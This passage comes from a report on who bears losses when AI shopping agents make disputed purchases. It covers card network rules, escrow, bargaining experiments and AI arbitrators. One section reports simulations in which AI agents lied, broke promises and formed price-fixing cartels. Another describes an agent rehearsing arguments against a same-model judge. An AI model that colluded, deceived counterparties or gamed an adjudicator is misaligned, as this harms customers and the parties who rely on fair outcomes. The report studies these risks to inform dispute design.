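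| The owner did not mention returns, and the listing stated "final sale" | The owner | The owner, unless the bank takes their side |
| The listing data sent to the agent left out "final sale" | The seller | The seller |

The first row is the hardest to put into practice because neither the owner nor the seller made the mistake. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) finds no card network rule that makes the agent's provider liable. Chargeflow sells tools for fighting chargebacks, so it has an interest in stressing the risk to merchants. Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. But the rules set no procedure for disputes over agents, and Visa has not explained how a bank should weigh this clause when a customer complains.

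An enforcement lawyer from New York argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The provider is the only party that can fix the software, and it can spot a mistake that recurs across thousands of customers. The objection is that the provider would also have to cover losses caused by vague instructions and dishonest owners. In a payment company's analysis, *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh expects some shoppers to claim falsely that their agent "went rogue".

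American Express sets sensible limits on which agent purchases it covers. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, the company would cover a purchase by a registered agent that differs from what the customer had confirmed, once the customer has tried to return the item where possible. It may refuse claims based on subjective requests, such as for the "best" lamp. The owner in the first row would have a good claim, but the owner in the second probably would not, because the agent did everything the instruction required.

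### Getting the money back

How the agent paid can matter more than who was right. A card payment can be reversed through a chargeback, but some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins without a human involved. The payment settles instantly, and the buyer has no right to reverse it. The companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze or undo a transfer, but most do so only at the request of a court or government. An adjudicator who ordered a refund for the lamp would therefore depend on the seller to pay it.

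Escrow would solve this problem. A third party would hold the $50 until the sale was complete or an adjudicator decided who should get it. AP2 does not include escrow or dispute resolution, so *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a second standard to specify how to hold payments, when a party may file a claim and how to settle compensation.

Holding $50 in escrow for ten days costs the seller about 11 cents if the seller could otherwise earn 8 percent a year on the money. A small seller who needs the cash for stock may find it harder to wait. For a final-sale item, escrow could also give the owner a day to cancel before the seller ships, which might prevent a dispute. Escrow makes less sense when an agent pays two cents to read a web page, because any review would cost more than the payment and the agent can stop buying from that site instead.

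### What exists in December 2026

Agents already spend real money. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for American Pro subscribers on 13 November, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to Chargeflow, users approve each purchase with a biometric check, and the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details they saw. Under its terms, OpenAI does not decide or pay for refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

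Some other systems have handled live payments but are still closer to tests. Visa's July announcement involved four European merchants and more than 30 card issuers, according to TinyFish, which describes the purchases as "not controlled demos". But they appear to belong to Visa's Agentic Ready programme, which Visa describes as a way to test agent payments in controlled environments with live cards and real merchants. Mastercard and the bank Santander completed a live agent payment in March, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. These trials show that an agent can pay securely, but provide little evidence of what happens when its owner objects to a payment.

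Protection against agent errors is less advanced. American Express announced its cover in April, but the terms describe it as something for "the future". Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the customer and the merchant when only the agent had made a mistake, but the published terms promise payment only to customers. Chargeflow reports that a British Treasury consultation on agent payments closed on 6 October and that the government had not published a response by mid-November.

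Escrow and reputation systems for agents are mostly proposals. Suresh calls it a "natural next step" to score individual agents on measures such as how often their purchases end in returns or chargebacks. One escrow design came from an AI agent, in a February post titled "When Agents Need to Sue Each Other". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces the post. The design includes a payment vault, spending limits, and arbitrators who put up collateral and can split the money between the parties. The post calls this a complete legal system but gives no cases. If the arbitrators could lose their collateral for disagreeing with one another, they would be tempted, like UMA's voters, to follow the expected majority.

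On 4 December, Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform where businesses, customers and AI agents can settle disputes by agreement or mediation. The platform opened this week and has no track record yet.

Outcome data may remain scarce even as disputes become common. TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, so a bank files a dispute over such a purchase as fraud or as a complaint about the goods, depending on what the agent's owner claims. Unless someone separately marks which purchases agents made, nobody can count these disputes or tell who won them.

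### Stronger agents got better deals

Bargaining experiments are relevant because most dispute systems ask the parties to negotiate first. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, with $100 each, then traded on the office chat system without human approval of any deal.

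Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. If a shop had sold it as a final sale, the purchase could easily have led to a dispute about whether the agent had the authority to make it.

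In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku, the weaker model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so people with Haiku did worse by roughly an eighth of that, whether they were buying or selling. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

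The market was friendly and the participants were volunteers, so the gap could be larger or smaller among real businesses. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this result, since it charges more for the stronger model. But the random assignment makes this good evidence that the model itself mattered. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models that bargained for consumers, along with cases of overspending.

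The side an agent is on can also matter. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models as both buyer and seller, with 600 negotiations per model in each role. Twelve captured more of the available gains as sellers, and the difference was statistically clear for nine of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap. It accepted 99.8 percent of feasible deals as a buyer but 96.5 percent as a seller, so its advantage as a seller may have come partly from walking away more often. Walking away would favor the seller in a refund dispute, because the seller already has the money.

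Agents may also settle on terms that have little to do with the merits. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents understood what they were told about the other side's wants but did not reliably use it to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the final terms. If the seller's agent opens with a $5 refund for the cracked lamp, the parties may settle for less than if it had opened with $20, even though the photographs are the same.

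Agents do not always settle quickly either. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), 99.4 percent of those in which the seller went first ended in a deal. They took three rounds on average, twice as many as perfectly rational bargainers would take. The deals captured 96 percent of the possible gains before losses from delay and 66 percent after them, compared with 93 percent for the rational bargainers. How much this matters in a real dispute depends on how much the parties lose with each extra round, and agents can exchange offers in seconds.

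eBay could treat an amicable settlement as a good sign, because buyers who settled went on to spend the most. A settlement between agents is weaker evidence that both owners did well. Either side should be able to skip the negotiation and ask for a decision, as on eBay, so that the owner of a weaker agent does not have to accept whatever it can negotiate.

### Broken agreements that nobody should enforce

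Agents in a harsher experiment lied to each other and broke promises. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, had three agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents could email one another, trade and send money. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, they knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models.

In a simulated vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Both that article and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) report that Opus 5 won with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average over five runs without competitors. In the competitive round of 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400,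 and Opus 5, which broke the most agreements, finished second with about $7,000.

Opus 5 broke a promise to fix prices, and an adjudicator could easily prove this from the email logs alone. But enforcing the promise would have made customers pay more. Adjudicators of agent disputes must therefore be able to reject a claim when the agreement harms people outside the case. They may also need to report such agreements, since agents that keep to them will never bring a dispute.

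More than one model has this problem. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote. The agents in these simulations had been told to make money, so the results do not show how often agents collude in real markets.

Many real conflicts may begin with poor choices instead of lies. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) had 100 customers' agents order from 300 simulated restaurants. An order was worth something to the customer only if it included everything they had asked for:

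customer's benefit = value × fit − price, where fit is 1 or 0

A customer who values a meal at $20 and pays $10 gains $10 if the order is right and loses $10 if anything required is missing. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models should do better, but a long list of options will still give an agent more chances to pick something its owner doesn't want.

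### What happens when filing, appealing and renaming are free

Claims that are not worth a person's time can be worth filing for an agent, since filing takes an agent almost no effort. Appeals change even more. On the imaginary platform described earlier, people appealed 1.09 percent of 100,000 decisions, and a perfect reviewer reversed 55 percent of the decisions appealed. If agents appealed every loss automatically, the same reviewer would reverse 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions. The overturn rate would then equal the 2 percent error rate, but the platform would have about 92 times as many appeals to review.

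Default decisions should become less common, because an agent does not forget a deadline or leave a letter unopened. Agents that answer within seconds could also allow much shorter deadlines. But a fault at one provider might stop thousands of agents from responding at once, and their owners might not find out until they had lost their cases. Notice to the agent should therefore not count as notice to the owner when the owner could lose a significant amount.

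Penalties work badly against an agent that can return under a new name. Suppose a new identity costs $2 and a dishonest seller's agent can take 20 orders at $50 before the first complaint. It can abandon its ruined reputation and still be $998 ahead. A registry could require a deposit of more than $1,000, but honest new sellers would have to pay it too. Tying an agent's reputation to a verified person or company would usually work better. A reputation can also become out of date if the provider changes the model behind the name.

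### When the judge and a party share a model

An AI judge that runs on the same model as the agents could be neutral between the parties and still reject valid complaints, because it may misread instructions the same way the agents did. Suppose shopping agents misread their owners' instructions in 1,000 purchases and every owner complains. A judge that runs on an unrelated model might misread 100 of those instructions, while one that runs on the agents' model might misread 600 and so reject most of the complaints. These numbers are invented, but models from the same developer do tend to make similar mistakes.

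If the seller's agent runs on the same model as the arbitrator, it can also test its argument before submitting it. It could write 500 versions, have a copy of the model judge each one, and submit the most successful. A buyer whose agent runs on a different model would have less idea of what persuades the arbitrator.

When both parties use the same model, they may settle more easily. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that, in bargaining tests, most models made deals more often with opponents from the same series. This might save time in a dispute, but two agents can also agree quickly because they share a misunderstanding. The study concerns bargaining, so it cannot show whether an AI judge would favour a party that runs on the same model as the judge. Researchers could test this by giving AI judges from several developers the same cases, with known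 answers, and changing only which model wrote each side's argument.

An operator could choose the judge's model at random from several developers after both sides have filed. This would make it harder for the parties to rehearse against the judge, but it would not remove mistakes that all the models share.

### Only the owners can feel unfairly treated

A polite hearing has no value to an agent unless it affects the result. An agent's acceptance of a decision also doesn't show whether the process was fair, because its owner or provider may have told it to accept every loss under $20.

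Owners have opinions about fairness, but they may not know enough to judge it. In *Project Deal*, people rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, even though the owners of Haiku agents did worse. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If preferences were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

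An agent's owner who sees only "refund agreed: $15" cannot tell that a better agent would have got $30, whereas a person who negotiates directly at least knows what the other side said. Satisfaction surveys would probably miss this disadvantage, so operators who want to detect it would have to compare the results of similar cases across models.

### Can protocols prevent the dispute?

The final-sale dispute would not have happened if the listing had marked the lamp as non-returnable in a standard field and the payment system had required the owner's approval for such items. Protocols can already enforce some limits. FBT Gibbons describes payment tokens that work only for one merchant and one cart total, so an agent cannot use them to spend more or to buy from another merchant. Such limits are easy to enforce, apply equally to every owner, and do not depend on how well an agent argues.

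Asking the owner about everything would be safer still, and many people would like that. Payment companies are promoting agents that buy on their own, but shoppers "still want the final click", as the headline of Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, puts it. Yet an agent that interrupts constantly saves little time. A simple rule is to ask when

chance that the owner would object × loss if they do > cost of asking

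If 4 percent of owners would reject a final-sale lamp for $50, asking the owner first saves $2 on average. If the lamp is returnable and a mistake costs only $8 in postage and trouble, asking saves 32 cents. If the interruption takes 50 cents' worth of the owner's time, asking is worthwhile only for the final-sale lamp. Even when asking is worthwhile, an owner who receives 30 requests a week may start approving them without reading.

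Parties can also disagree about what a standard field means. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that two organisations can use the same message format and still understand its contents differently. A seller might mark a lamp "refundable" and mean store credit, while the buyer's agent takes it to mean cash. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) points out that human shoppers notice changes, interpret unclear descriptions and contact support, and that using an agent removes part of that safeguard.

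Business purchases add another difficulty, because several agents may check an order before anyone approves it. If a compliance agent approves 500 lamps from one factory and the seller's agent then substitutes another factory, the buyer may have a valid approval only for the original order. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) argues that the record must therefore keep the link between each check and the final decision when a proposal changes.

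A protocol cannot check a fact that it does not record. If a lamp arrives with a cracked base, the buyer's and seller's agents may both have followed their instructions exactly. Their signed logs will match on the price, the address and the delivery time, but neither will show who broke the lamp.
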